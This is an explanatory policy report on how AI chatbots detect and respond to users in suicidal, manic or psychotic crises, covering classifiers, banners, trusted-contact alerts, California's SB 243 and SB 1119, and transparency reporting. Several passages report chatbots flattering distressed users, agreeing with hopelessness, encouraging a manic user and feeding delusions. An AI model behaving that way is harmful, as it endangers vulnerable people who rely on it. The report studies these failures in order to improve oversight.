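# What AI labs should disclose about how their models handle users in crisis

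## What happens when a chatbot user is in crisis

Many people tell general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini that they are doing badly. Some are thinking of suicide or of hurting themselves. Others show signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions) or mania (abnormally high energy and confidence, often on very little sleep). A *user in crisis* is a person whose messages suggest any of these. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes chatbots as de facto mental health support for millions of people, and for up to one in eight American adolescents.

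Search engines have shown crisis hotline numbers for more than a decade. A chatbot company has a harder job, because the person keeps talking and may come back tomorrow. The company has to decide what the model writes, what else appears on the screen, and whether a person looks at the conversation. Its written rules for these decisions are its *crisis protocol*, and anything the service does because it detected a crisis is an *intervention*. Unlike a chatbot, a therapist who faces the same decisions works under a legal duty of care.

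### From a message to an intervention

Daniel, an invented user, is 26 and has lost his job. His chatbot is a composite, and most of its later steps are taken from ChatGPT. While using it to write a cover letter, he says that his family would be better off without him, then goes back to the letter. An hour later he writes that he does not want to be alive.

The first remark doesn't mention suicide, but a clinician would probably notice it, since feeling like a burden is one of two states that a leading theory of suicide links to the wish to die (the other is feeling cut off from people). Software can miss it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a message may look ordinary alone but alarming beside an earlier one, and the earlier one may be in a different chat. OpenAI's remedy is the "safety summary", a short note about past warning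 signs that a model writes and the system keeps for a limited time. Daniel may also hide what he means. People who fear forced hospitalisation often avoid saying they are suicidal, and some users present their questions as fiction or research.

The model learns in training to recognise distress, and a separate *classifier* runs alongside it. Anthropic, in a December 2025 post on user wellbeing, defined a classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations, in this case for moments when a person might need support. Either can fail. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that some content got past its blocks, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious it was. Mania was a particular weakness. OpenAI's example was a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says he can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might then have taken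 this for play and encouraged him. OpenAI retrained the model on such cases that autumn.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them towards help. This training can become less reliable in long conversations. The model may give a hotline at the first mention of suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules. It may also agree too readily with a user who feels hopeless. A model can also make the opposite mistake and withdraw from the user. Saltz and Leibowicz report a finding by Judd and colleagues (2025) that one open-source model became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of suicide risk increased, which is contrary to good clinical practice. Clinicians themselves don't fully agree on what a good reply is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*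 (2025) reports that when the company asked clinicians to judge replies to distressed users, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

If Daniel is using Claude and the classifier flags his conversation, he may also see a banner offering helplines. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a detection system separate from the model displays the banner, then does not show it again for about two hours. Daniel wrote his second message, in which he finally spoke plainly, an hour after his first. If the first message triggered the banner, only the model's reply to the second could point him to help.

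ChatGPT can also move a sensitive conversation to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's reason was that this model applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (Axios, 2025). The switch happens only if the system detects that a conversation is sensitive, so any conversation it misses stays with the original model.

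The next step is human review, which for adults on ChatGPT is part of an optional feature described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). When automated monitoring detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact they chose, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person themselves. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief alert that gives the general reason but no transcript. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour.

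The trusted contact feature can fail in several ways. Daniel must have chosen a contact beforehand, and that person must have accepted within a week. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, repeats this condition and warns that the feature is not an emergency service. *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (NPR, 2026) reports that neither its reporter nor her editor had ever seen a prompt to set it up, and that it did not work in voice conversations. Reviewers can misjudge a case or reach it late. A user who fears exposure may close the chat after learning that someone might be told.

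If Daniel had been sixteen and his account had been linked to a parent's, reviewers would have looked for signs of acute distress and the parent would have received the alert. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a teenager can be linked to only one parent at a time, the controls don't include real-time monitoring, and either person can unlink the accounts, though the parent is notified if the teenager does.

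The response seldom goes further. In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. A month later, according to *Introducing parental controls* (2025), it was still working out when to call emergency services if it could not reach a parent. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that called the police over self-harm or connected the user directly to a human helper. Reports can also come from outside the chat, such as from a worried relative, and Anthropic's published crisis protocol has a separate procedure for them.

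### Model, product and policy

Saltz and Leibowicz sort the work behind such a chain into three layers. The model layer is what the developer trains the model to do, which here means the reply Daniel receives. The product layer is everything he sees and uses, including the banner, the settings page and the alert. The policy layer is the company's rules and the processes staff and automated systems use to review conversations. The layers are not strictly separate, and a classifier could reasonably go under product or policy.

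Companies test each layer differently. They test the model with batches of prompts and with red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to provoke a bad answer. They test the product by watching people use it. For policy, a trust-and-safety team checks whether reviewers apply the rules correctly. A good result for one layer is therefore weak evidence about the others. Daniel could get an excellent reply from the model while the classifier failed to flag him, so no banner would appear and no reviewer would see the conversation. He could also see a banner but get a terrible reply.

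Anthropic's tests from late 2025 show that a score may apply only to the conditions tested. The company ran them without the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives before every conversation on Claude.ai. That is a sensible way to study the model's own tendencies, but Claude.ai users do not encounter the model in that configuration. Even for the model alone, scores on single messages were a poor guide to scores in longer conversations. On single messages with clear risk, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.5, did so 98.6% of the time. In conversations of several turns, the rates were 56% and 86%.

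### Prevalence, precision and recall

Judging the detection step requires three quantities. Suppose clinicians read twenty conversations in full and decide that four involve a user in crisis, while a classifier flags five of the same twenty.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Not in crisis | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

*Prevalence* is the share of conversations that truly belong to the category, here 4 of 20, or 20%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real, 3 of 5, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of real cases that the classifier flagged, 3 of 4, or 75%. The number of missed crises, here the one unflagged case in the top row, matters most and is the hardest to get, because in live use (real conversations with the released product) nobody has a reason to look at unflagged conversations.

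Real prevalence is far lower than 20%, which sharply reduces precision. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that the weekly rate of suicidal planning or intent was about 15 in 10,000 users. If a classifier catches 12 of those 15 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 100 people who are not in crisis. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is about 11%. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

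A company can raise recall by flagging on weaker evidence, but this produces more false alarms. OpenAI, for parental alerts, and Anthropic, for its banner, have both said they would rather err on the side of false alarms. Daniel can dismiss a banner he does not need, but a mistaken message to a parent may do real damage at home, so a precision figure is hard to interpret unless the company says which intervention it belongs to.

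### What clinicians know about suicidal crises

Suicide risk can change quickly. Saltz and Leibowicz describe people shifting towards crisis and back towards stability, sometimes within one conversation. Research that surveys people several times a day supports this. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a 2022 review of 23 such studies, found that suicidal thoughts vary substantially over time, and the study protocol *Proximal Risk for Suicide*, also from 2022, describes suicidal crises as typically brief. A label that a system attaches to a user at nine o'clock may therefore be wrong by ten, and any account of how a company handled a case should include delays in its response.

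Nobody can reliably predict which individuals will die by suicide. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. Of the people the algorithms marked as high risk, between 6% and 17% went on to have the predicted outcome, either suicide or self-harm that needed hospital treatment. Much of the difficulty is that these outcomes are uncommon. About one person in 10,000 in the general population dies by suicide in a year, so if an algorithm of roughly this quality screened that population, only about 0.1% of the people it marked as high risk would die by suicide within the year. Among people recently discharged after hospital treatment for self-harm, 16% harm themselves again within a year, and the same algorithm would be correct for 66% of those it marked as likely to do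 so.

Under the 2022 guideline from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), as summarised in the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, clinicians should not use risk tools to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* also calls risk prediction unreliable. In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel object that NICE based a definitive recommendation on a review that included very little evidence. This is a fair criticism of how strongly the recommendation is worded, but a later, larger review by Spittal and colleagues still found the algorithms too inaccurate for screening.

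Those algorithms were built to forecast an event, mostly from health records. A chatbot's classifier has the more modest task of recognising what a person is expressing now, and it may do that well without predicting anything. A company that reports how many users it flagged is counting expressions of distress, and it should not present that figure as the number of people who would otherwise have died.

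A helpline number is also less than a safety plan, which is a written document that a person at risk makes with someone's help, listing their warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to put dangerous means out of reach. Saltz and Leibowicz state that "call 988", the American crisis line, is not a safety plan. Anthropic now pairs its helpline links with a five-minute planning tool from the nonprofit Koko, and advises people to make the plan when they are feeling steadier. Some users will not call a helpline because they fear the police or a psychiatric hold. The number of helpline banners a company displayed is worth knowing, but it does not measure how many people reached help.

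### Disclosure and verification

A company's statement about how it handles crises is *disclosure*. *Verification* requires that someone else can show the statement to be true or false, and much of what companies now publish doesn't allow this. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50% on its internal tests, but it didn't give the starting rate. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which are very different levels of safety. OpenAI also told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption", without giving a number.

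Outsiders can check some things without the company's help. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, discussed suicidal thoughts explicitly on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no parent alerts. This shows that parents cannot count on an alert, but calculating the failure rate across all linked accounts would require OpenAI's own records.

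Users mainly need companies to disclose, before a conversation starts, who may read it and whom the company may contact. Parents need to know what triggers an alert, and because they can hardly stage a crisis to test it, they depend on someone else to verify it. When a patient mentions talking to a chatbot at night, clinicians need a description of how it is likely to reply and some assurance that the description holds in long conversations. Regulators need both disclosure and verification, along with the power to demand records where a company's statement is vague. Courts now hear claims that chatbots contributed to deaths, and they have to establish what happened in one particular conversation, which they can't do from average results.

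Researchers do much of the verification that the others rely on, and they need data to do it. Participants at the Partnership on AI's March 2026 workshop, including lab staff, broadly agreed that it is not enough for companies to grade their own systems against their own rubrics. One recurring proposal was for a trusted third party to store sensitive conversations and let researchers study them outside any one lab.

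## Publishing the crisis protocol and meeting the law

A lab disclosing how its models handle users in crisis has to start with what the law already requires it to publish. The most direct rule so far is California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. Companies it covers have had to publish a crisis protocol since January 2026 and must report numbers starting in July 2027.

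### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) applies to any *operator*, which it defines as anyone who makes a "companion chatbot platform" available to a user in the state. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The operator's location is irrelevant, so the Chinese lab DeepSeek is in the same position as OpenAI if Californians can use its app. When a start-up builds a companion app on another company's model, the wording suggests that the start-up is the operator, because it offers the platform.

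An operator may let its chatbot talk to users only if it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide), suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a *referral notification*, a message that points users who express any of these to a hotline or crisis text line. The operator must also publish "details on the protocol" on its website. The law does not define "details", and a single page of general statements may well be enough.

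From July 1, 2027, each operator must also report annually to the Office of Suicide Prevention, a state body that will post the data online. The report must include the number of referral notifications in the preceding calendar year, the protocols for detecting and responding to users' suicidal ideation, and the protocols that "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". The legislature presumably meant harmful responses, though the last phrase, read literally, would bar any response on the subject, which is poor clinical practice. The first report covers 2026, so operators should have been counting notifications since January 2026.

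The report may include only those three things, so a company that wants to publish its false alarms or missed cases will have to do so elsewhere.

SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, but it doesn't require them to report the results. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that the law defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation". A classifier checked against clinicians' judgments would presumably qualify, but one whose designers had only read some of the literature might too. The law doesn't cover psychosis or mania, so a company could comply in full and publish nothing about how its chatbot handles a user who believes it is sending him on secret missions.

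SB 243 provides little enforcement. A person injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. But as the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2025) explained while the bill was pending, nobody can sue over a procedural lapse that led to no tangible harm. A vague protocol is such a lapse, and SB 243 gives no agency the job of deciding whether a protocol is good enough. The California Department of Public Health (2025) plans to review the companies' data and use it to make policy recommendations.

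### What the legislature took out

Earlier drafts would have made much more information public. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a spring 2025 version already required a yearly report and regular audits. The July version specified the figures.

| July 2025 draft | Law as signed |
|---|---|
| Number of times the operator detected suicidal ideation | Number of referral notifications |
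| Number of times the chatbot itself brought up suicide | Description of protocols meant to prevent harmful responses |
| Regular audits by an independent third party, with a public summary | No audits |

The second row is the most serious loss because it was the only figure about the chatbot's own misconduct. Losing the first row, the count of detections, also matters. A count of referrals is hard to interpret alone because it rises with the number of users and with false alarms. Comparing it with the count of detections would at least have shown how often a system noticed a crisis and sent no referral.

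The Assembly made these cuts in September 2025, a few days before the final votes. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) records that the amendments significantly narrowed the bill and eliminated the audits. It also quotes a letter of support from the California State Association of Psychiatrists, which praised the bill for making operators track and report detected suicidal ideation, a requirement the bill no longer contained by the time of the analysis.

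Two objections probably contributed, the first of them constitutional. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court had blocked key parts of a California law that made social media platforms report how they define and moderate hate speech and misinformation. The court treated such reports as compelled speech, which a state can rarely justify. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary warned that SB 243's two counts might have the same problem, even though they contained no transcripts or names. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to requiring a protocol at all, partly because nobody could tell what it had to contain to satisfy the law.

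The other objection was cost. *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (Bennett, 2025) quotes the trade association TechNet, which argued that reports and audits would be expensive for general-purpose models and do little for users. None of the legislative analyses shows which objection was decisive. A referral count is at least easier to defend in court than a detection count, because it describes the company's own messages rather than what its users said.

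### Whether the law covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

TechNet also complained that the definition of a companion chatbot still covered general-purpose models. It asked whether a model that runs a mock job interview is meeting a user's social needs. The legislature responded by exempting bots used *only* for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, as well as smart speakers and some video game characters, but it did not exempt general-purpose assistants. People confide in ChatGPT as well as using it to draft cover letters, so it seems unlikely to qualify as a tool used only for productivity.

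*Companion chatbots* (2026), which staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in April for a later bill, also states that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots. Many of these models speak in the first person, use emotional language and remember earlier chats, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that ChatGPT can "act like a friend".

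The same analysis then makes the question less clear by describing SB 243 as limited to platforms that offer several chatbots, presumably because the law's definition of a platform uses the plural "chatbots". That reading would exempt a company with a single assistant, but it is weak because California's codes ordinarily treat the plural as including the singular, and ChatGPT also hosts a store of custom chatbots. No court has settled the point. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Companion chatbots* (2026), on a bill called SB 300, quotes industry groups as saying in July 2026 that nobody had yet fully implemented, interpreted or enforced SB 243.

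Anthropic appears to be acting as though the law covers Claude. Its protocol's title uses the statute's phrase, "suicidal ideation, suicide, and self-harm", with one word changed. The protocol has a section headed "Evidence-based Methods" and ends with a warning that the service may not suit minors, which SB 243 separately requires. Waiting for a court ruling before publishing anything exposes a lab to legal risk and saves it only a few pages of writing.

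### Laws and bills since SB 243

California added a stricter law for children, SB 1119, in September 2026. It is called "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, which supported the bill. Most of the law's requirements take effect on July 1, 2027.

Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that determines a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must take at least one of two steps. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, provided this would not put the child in serious danger, and tell the child it is doing so, or it can give the child a quick way to connect directly with the 988 crisis line. An operator that always chooses the second step never has to alert a parent at this stage. The duty to tell a parent becomes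 firmer only if the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, which is a stronger requirement than the enacted text contains.

An operator that allows children to use its service must publish a child safety policy with a "high-level description" of its crisis protocol, and independent auditors must check its compliance by 2029. A separate law, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids from risks* (2026), creates a registry of AI auditors who are financially independent of the companies they audit. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of SB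 1119 and $15,000 for an intentional one. A bad child safety policy is therefore riskier for a company than a bad SB 243 protocol. Companies that exclude children avoid most of these rules and need only publish how they check ages. Anthropic could be one of these companies because it requires Claude.ai users to be adults.

SB 1119, like SB 243, lost some of its precision as it moved through the legislature. According to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026), the June 2026 version gave operators 12 hours to notify a parent, required the state's Attorney General to publish an annual report on the audits, and let qualified researchers study audit data. The final version requires notice "as soon as practicable" and omits the annual report and researcher access. Given the records, an outsider can check whether a company met a 12-hour deadline, but whether it gave notice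 "as soon as practicable" is open to legal dispute.

AB 1988, the most ambitious bill on human review, did not become law. It would have required operators to warn a user after a first "credible crisis expression", meaning a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until an employee or agent of the company had read the conversation and recorded a decision. From 2028, operators would also have had to report every detected expression, the length of every pause and the action taken, which would have restored the detection count cut from SB 243. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) shows that the bill passed the Assembly, but that its author cancelled three Senate committee hearings in June 2026, including the one marked final.

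AB 1988 would have required better disclosure than any law California has enacted, but it set no deadline for the human review, a serious flaw in crisis care. An earlier version limited the pause to 20 minutes. Under the later one, a person who wrote twice at 3 a.m. that she wanted to die could have lost the conversation until a reviewer came on shift. She would have seen the number for 988 during the pause, and according to the bill's findings, interrupting rumination reduces impulsive acts. But users would also have learned from the first warning what not to say if they wanted the chatbot to keep talking.

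New York and California both adopted AI companion laws in 2025, New York first. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York's law, S-3008C, forbids companies to offer AI companions without "reasonable efforts" to detect and address self-harm. It also requires a reminder every three hours, for users of any age, that the companion is an AI. Its definition of a companion is slightly narrower than California's because it refers to a system's ability to remember users and start conversations unprompted. Both states require companies to act on self-harm, but only California also requires them to publish their protocol and report. Maine and Utah passed chatbot laws in 2025 too, but these concern telling people that they are talking to a machine.

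The EU's AI Act similarly requires that people be told they are dealing with AI, but it has no rule specific to users in crisis. In the United States, the GUARD Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, combined disclosure rules with a ban on AI companions for minors. For now, a lab writing a crisis disclosure for the American market mainly has to meet California's requirements.

### What the labs have published

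OpenAI's rules have changed the most since August 2025, when the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police. In September 2025 it introduced alerts to parents. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT may alert authorities when it detects suicidal thoughts in minors* reported that possibility, along with plans to estimate users' ages and give anyone who seemed under 18 a version of ChatGPT with limits on discussing suicide. OpenAI added the trusted contact for adults in 2026.

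For adults who never named a contact, the relevant text seems to be OpenAI's general moderation policy, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. Under it, OpenAI's team "may review flagged content to determine appropriate actions". The listed actions include warnings, limits on sharing and the loss of an account, but none is a form of help. OpenAI wrote the list for people who break its rules, and those rules prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, so the same policy covers suicidal users and spammers.

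Police referral is the hardest of these rules to settle. The committee's list of cases includes a 26-year-old man in Florida who, according to a lawsuit, told ChatGPT in August 2025 that his preparations for suicide were complete. Nobody alerted the authorities, and he died. But a known policy of calling the police would give people another reason to hide what they feel. If a classifier with the 11% precision of the earlier example sent officers directly, about nine in ten visits would be mistaken, so human review would have to come first.

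The committee also describes a case of harm to others, the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but had not told Canadian police. Deciding whom to tell can matter as much as detecting the threat. A company can publish its policy on contacting police, even if the policy is never to call them.

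Anthropic's protocol is easier to judge because it is a single document. It covers more situations than SB 243 requires. The helpline banner is also meant for people who ask how to help someone else and people working with fiction about suicide, so Anthropic's eventual referral count will include both groups. The only detail given about the separate procedure for concerns raised outside the chat is that it uses evidence-based methods to judge how specific and imminent the risk is. The document contains no rule on calling the police or contacting anyone the user knows.

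Anthropic does publish figures on other kinds of enforcement. For the first half of 2025, its transparency hub (Anthropic, 2025) lists about 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals, of which roughly 1,000 succeeded, and 613 pieces of content reported to the American clearinghouse for child abuse material. The section on suicide and self-harm links to the protocol but gives no figures.

Meta adopted a blunter rule in September 2025, when it began blocking its chatbots from talking with teenagers about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating and pointing them to expert resources instead (DRG News, 2025). Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, ended open-ended chat for under-18s that autumn. An outsider can easily test both rules with a teenager's account. But the rules may be unkind, because a teenager who has finally spoken up may hear only that the subject is closed.

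Pressure on the rest of the industry has come largely from law enforcement and the courts. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI's parent company, about chatbots that flatter users and feed their delusions. Google also faces a lawsuit over a 36-year-old man who died by suicide after Gemini allegedly drew him into a delusional romance. A suicide protocol like SB 243's would cover the suicidal crisis in such a case, but not the delusions that allegedly preceded it.

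### What a usable protocol contains

A protocol is useful to outsiders if it makes clear what should happen in a given case, so that they can notice when that doesn't happen. To do this, a protocol needs seven things, and Anthropic's document lacks most of them.

| Element | What to state | In Anthropic's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | The kinds of message that count, with examples, for suicide, self-harm, psychosis and mania | Broad categories for suicide and self-harm; nothing on psychosis or mania |
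| Actions | What the model, the product and the staff each do | The model's general manner and the banner; staff procedures unspecified |
| Time limits | The longest acceptable wait for each action | None |
| Staffing | Who reviews cases, with what training and at what hours | None |
| Languages | Where detection works, as well as where helplines exist | Helplines vary by region; nothing on detection |
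| Products | Which apps the protocol covers, and whether it extends to the developer interface | Detection and banner in the consumer app only |
| Change log | A date, a version number and what changed | None; the document is undated |

The row on products deserves more attention because other companies build their own apps on Claude through the developer interface, and nothing in the protocol suggests that Anthropic's banner appears in those apps. Under SB 243, the duty probably falls on whoever runs the app, which may be two people with no clinical adviser. A lab could at least state which safeguards its business customers receive and which they have to build themselves.

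The change log matters because these rules change quickly. OpenAI revised its policy on whom it contacts at least twice in about a year. A family, court or researcher reviewing a conversation needs to know which version applied at the time.

Companies have two reasons to keep their crisis protocols vague. If they publish exact triggers, some users will learn to avoid them, and if they promise to respond within an hour but take three, the promise becomes evidence against them. A company can partly address the first problem by publishing categories and sample messages, keeping the classifier's thresholds private and letting an auditor see the rest. The legal risk is real because injured people can sue under a law that doesn't define what a protocol must contain. Companies will stay vague until a law or a regulator specifies the contents, which would make vagueness risky too.

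### Rewriting one clause

The central clause of Anthropic's protocol instructs Claude.ai to show a banner with crisis resources *when its systems detect* possible thoughts of suicide or self-harm. A tester would struggle to show that the company had broken this clause. If someone writes that he wants to die and no banner appears, the company can answer that its systems did not detect anything. It would still be complying with the clause if detection failed nine times in ten.

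A version that an outsider could test would start from what the user writes. The languages, figures and dates here are invented:

> Claude.ai and its mobile apps show a helpline banner with the next reply when a user writes in English, Spanish or French that they want to die, plan to kill themselves or have just hurt themselves. The banner is in the same language as the message and appears for at least 95% of such messages. Apps that other companies build on Claude do not show it. Version 3 takes effect on February 1, 2027. Version 2 covered only English.

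A tester could write 200 messages of this kind, send them and count the banners. If the claim is true, about 190 should appear, and chance would rarely change the count by more than six or seven either way. A count of 170 would refute the claim. The tester would need a fresh account for each message, because the banner does not reappear for about two hours. She should also write her own messages, since a company could tune its system to any published set.

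This would still leave out Daniel's first remark, about his family being better off without him, which contains none of the listed statements. In its protocol, a company can promise a high rate for plain statements and a lower one for veiled statements. It could also admit that it doesn't know its rate for veiled statements, which would be more useful than a sentence that covers both kinds without committing to a rate for either.

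### Rules and judgment

Labs have been moving the other way, towards fewer fixed rules, most clearly in their *behavioural specifications*, the published descriptions of how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude mostly explains reasons and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec. These put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and favour help from people offline. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five broad values and removed much of the detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

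There is a good case against rigid rules for crisis conversations. A rule that the model must give a hotline number at every mention of suicide would apply to historians, novelists and widows, and it would make the model repeat the number to a suicidal person who already has it. Anthropic's constitution similarly warns that if Claude learned always to recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when that didn't serve the user, it might come to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Clinicians also haven't settled what the wording should be, which is another reason not to fix it in a rulebook.

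The drawback of a specification that asks for care and good judgment is that outsiders can no longer point to a breach. A company can defend almost any reply after the fact, and a critic can just as easily condemn it. Families in court and regulators reading a protocol are left arguing over matters of opinion.

The two positions mostly concern different layers of the system, so they conflict less than they seem to. The model needs judgment to reply to Daniel, and a lab can be open about this by publishing the criteria its graders use, with examples of replies they passed and failed. Other decisions are procedural, such as whether a banner appears, how soon a reviewer reads the conversation, who gets an alert and whether anyone calls the police. Hospitals and crisis lines write such procedures down, and there is no comparable reason to leave them to a model's discretion. The model also needs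 a few fixed rules, such as never giving instructions for self-harm and always mentioning a crisis service when someone first says plainly that they intend to die. A lab that removes detailed guidance from its behavioural specification should therefore check that these rules are still published somewhere.

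## Counting crises and interventions

SB 243 will make companies report a yearly count of referral notifications. Social media platforms have published similar counts for years, so we already know something about what outsiders can and can't learn from them.

### How transparency reports work

A *transparency report* is a periodic count of the content an online platform detected and the action it took. Facebook began publishing these figures in 2018, and its parent company, Meta, later added Instagram. The reports include a category for suicide and self-injury.

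Suppose someone posts a picture on Instagram that encourages others to cut themselves. If Meta removes the post or covers it with a warning, it counts the post as an item it has acted on. Meta also calculates a "proactive rate", the share of these items that its software found before any user reported them. The person who posted the picture can appeal, and Meta counts both the appeals and the posts it restores.

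These figures leave out every post that Meta missed. To account for those, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Reviewers label the content in a random sample of views. Meta samples views rather than posts because a post that a million people see does more harm than one that nobody opens. Violations of the suicide and self-injury rules are so rare that Meta has typically given only an upper limit, about 5 views in 10,000.

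A lab estimating the share of its users in crisis would have the same trouble with rare cases. If 15 in 10,000 users are in crisis, a random sample of 10,000 users will contain about 15, but it could easily contain 8 or 22 by chance. To bring the estimate within 10% of the truth, reviewers would have to read the conversations of roughly 256,000 people, which would take a lot of work and expose a lot of private distress to strangers.

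In Europe, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, requires transparency reports from all but small companies. Most platforms report once a year, and those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report every six months. They must report the number of complaints about content, the action they took on their own initiative, the appeals and reversals, and some indicator of how often their automated tools are wrong. The largest platforms must also say how many moderators they have for each EU language. Data collected since July 2025 must follow a common template that includes self-harm as a category. Platforms also send the European Commission a short statement of reasons for each moderation decision, and these statements go into a public database.

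### What outsiders have learned from them

The DSA reports have revealed information that companies would probably not have volunteered. X's first report, in late 2023, listed about 2,300 moderators for English and only one for each of several other EU languages. Anyone can use the public database to count the self-harm decisions a platform reported in a given week and how many of them were made by software alone. Nothing comparable exists for crisis conversations with chatbots.

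The counts themselves have been much harder to interpret. In spring 2020, Facebook acted on far less suicide and self-injury content than in the previous quarter. The company explained that it had sent its reviewers home because of Covid-19, and there was no reason to think people were posting less of it. A year later, the count jumped from 5.1 million items to 16.8 million in one quarter because Facebook had fixed a technical fault and gone back to find content it had missed. Without the company's explanations, readers could have mistaken both changes for changes in users' mental health.

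The proactive rate has misled people more seriously. In 2021, Facebook said it found about 97% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it. That year, former employee Frances Haugen disclosed documents that included an internal estimate that the company acted on only 3–5% of the hate speech on the platform. Both figures can be right, because the first leaves out everything Facebook never found. Facebook objected that removals were the wrong measure because it also reduced how many people saw such posts. That is reasonable for hate speech, but it would be a poor defence for a system meant to notice suicidal people.

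Prevalence is a better measure, though its meaning depends on the denominator. In an internal Instagram survey from 2021, 8.4% of users aged 13 to 15 said that in the past week they had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to do so. Both this figure and the upper limit of 5 views in 10,000 may be accurate, though a parent would want the figure about teenagers. If 5 in every 10,000 posts viewed break the rules, a teenager who looks at 200 posts a week has about a one in ten chance of seeing at least one that does. The figures also differ because the survey asked what users felt they had seen, which is broader than what breaks Meta's rules.

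Transparency reports also have a different purpose, which is to count violations. Meta's rules allow people to talk about their own suicidal thoughts, so a woman who posts that she wants to die doesn't belong in the count. A report on a chatbot's crisis handling should mainly count people like her.

Appeals are also a poor measure of chatbots' mistakes. On social media, they give some idea of how often a platform removes content by mistake, because the people affected complain. A chatbot user who should have been shown a helpline but wasn't has no decision to appeal and may not know that anything was missed. Appeals would help somewhat in counting mistaken alerts to parents and trusted contacts, since the people who receive them are likely to object.

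### OpenAI's estimates

The most informative counts any lab has published appear to be the estimates OpenAI released on October 27, 2025. They cover three categories, each measured by users and messages.

| Category | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15%, with explicit signs of possible planning or intent | 0.05%, with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent |
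| Psychosis or mania | 0.07%, with possible signs of an emergency | 0.01% |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15%, with possible signs of heightened attachment | 0.03% |

OpenAI gave only percentages. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so those percentages equal about 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent and about 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

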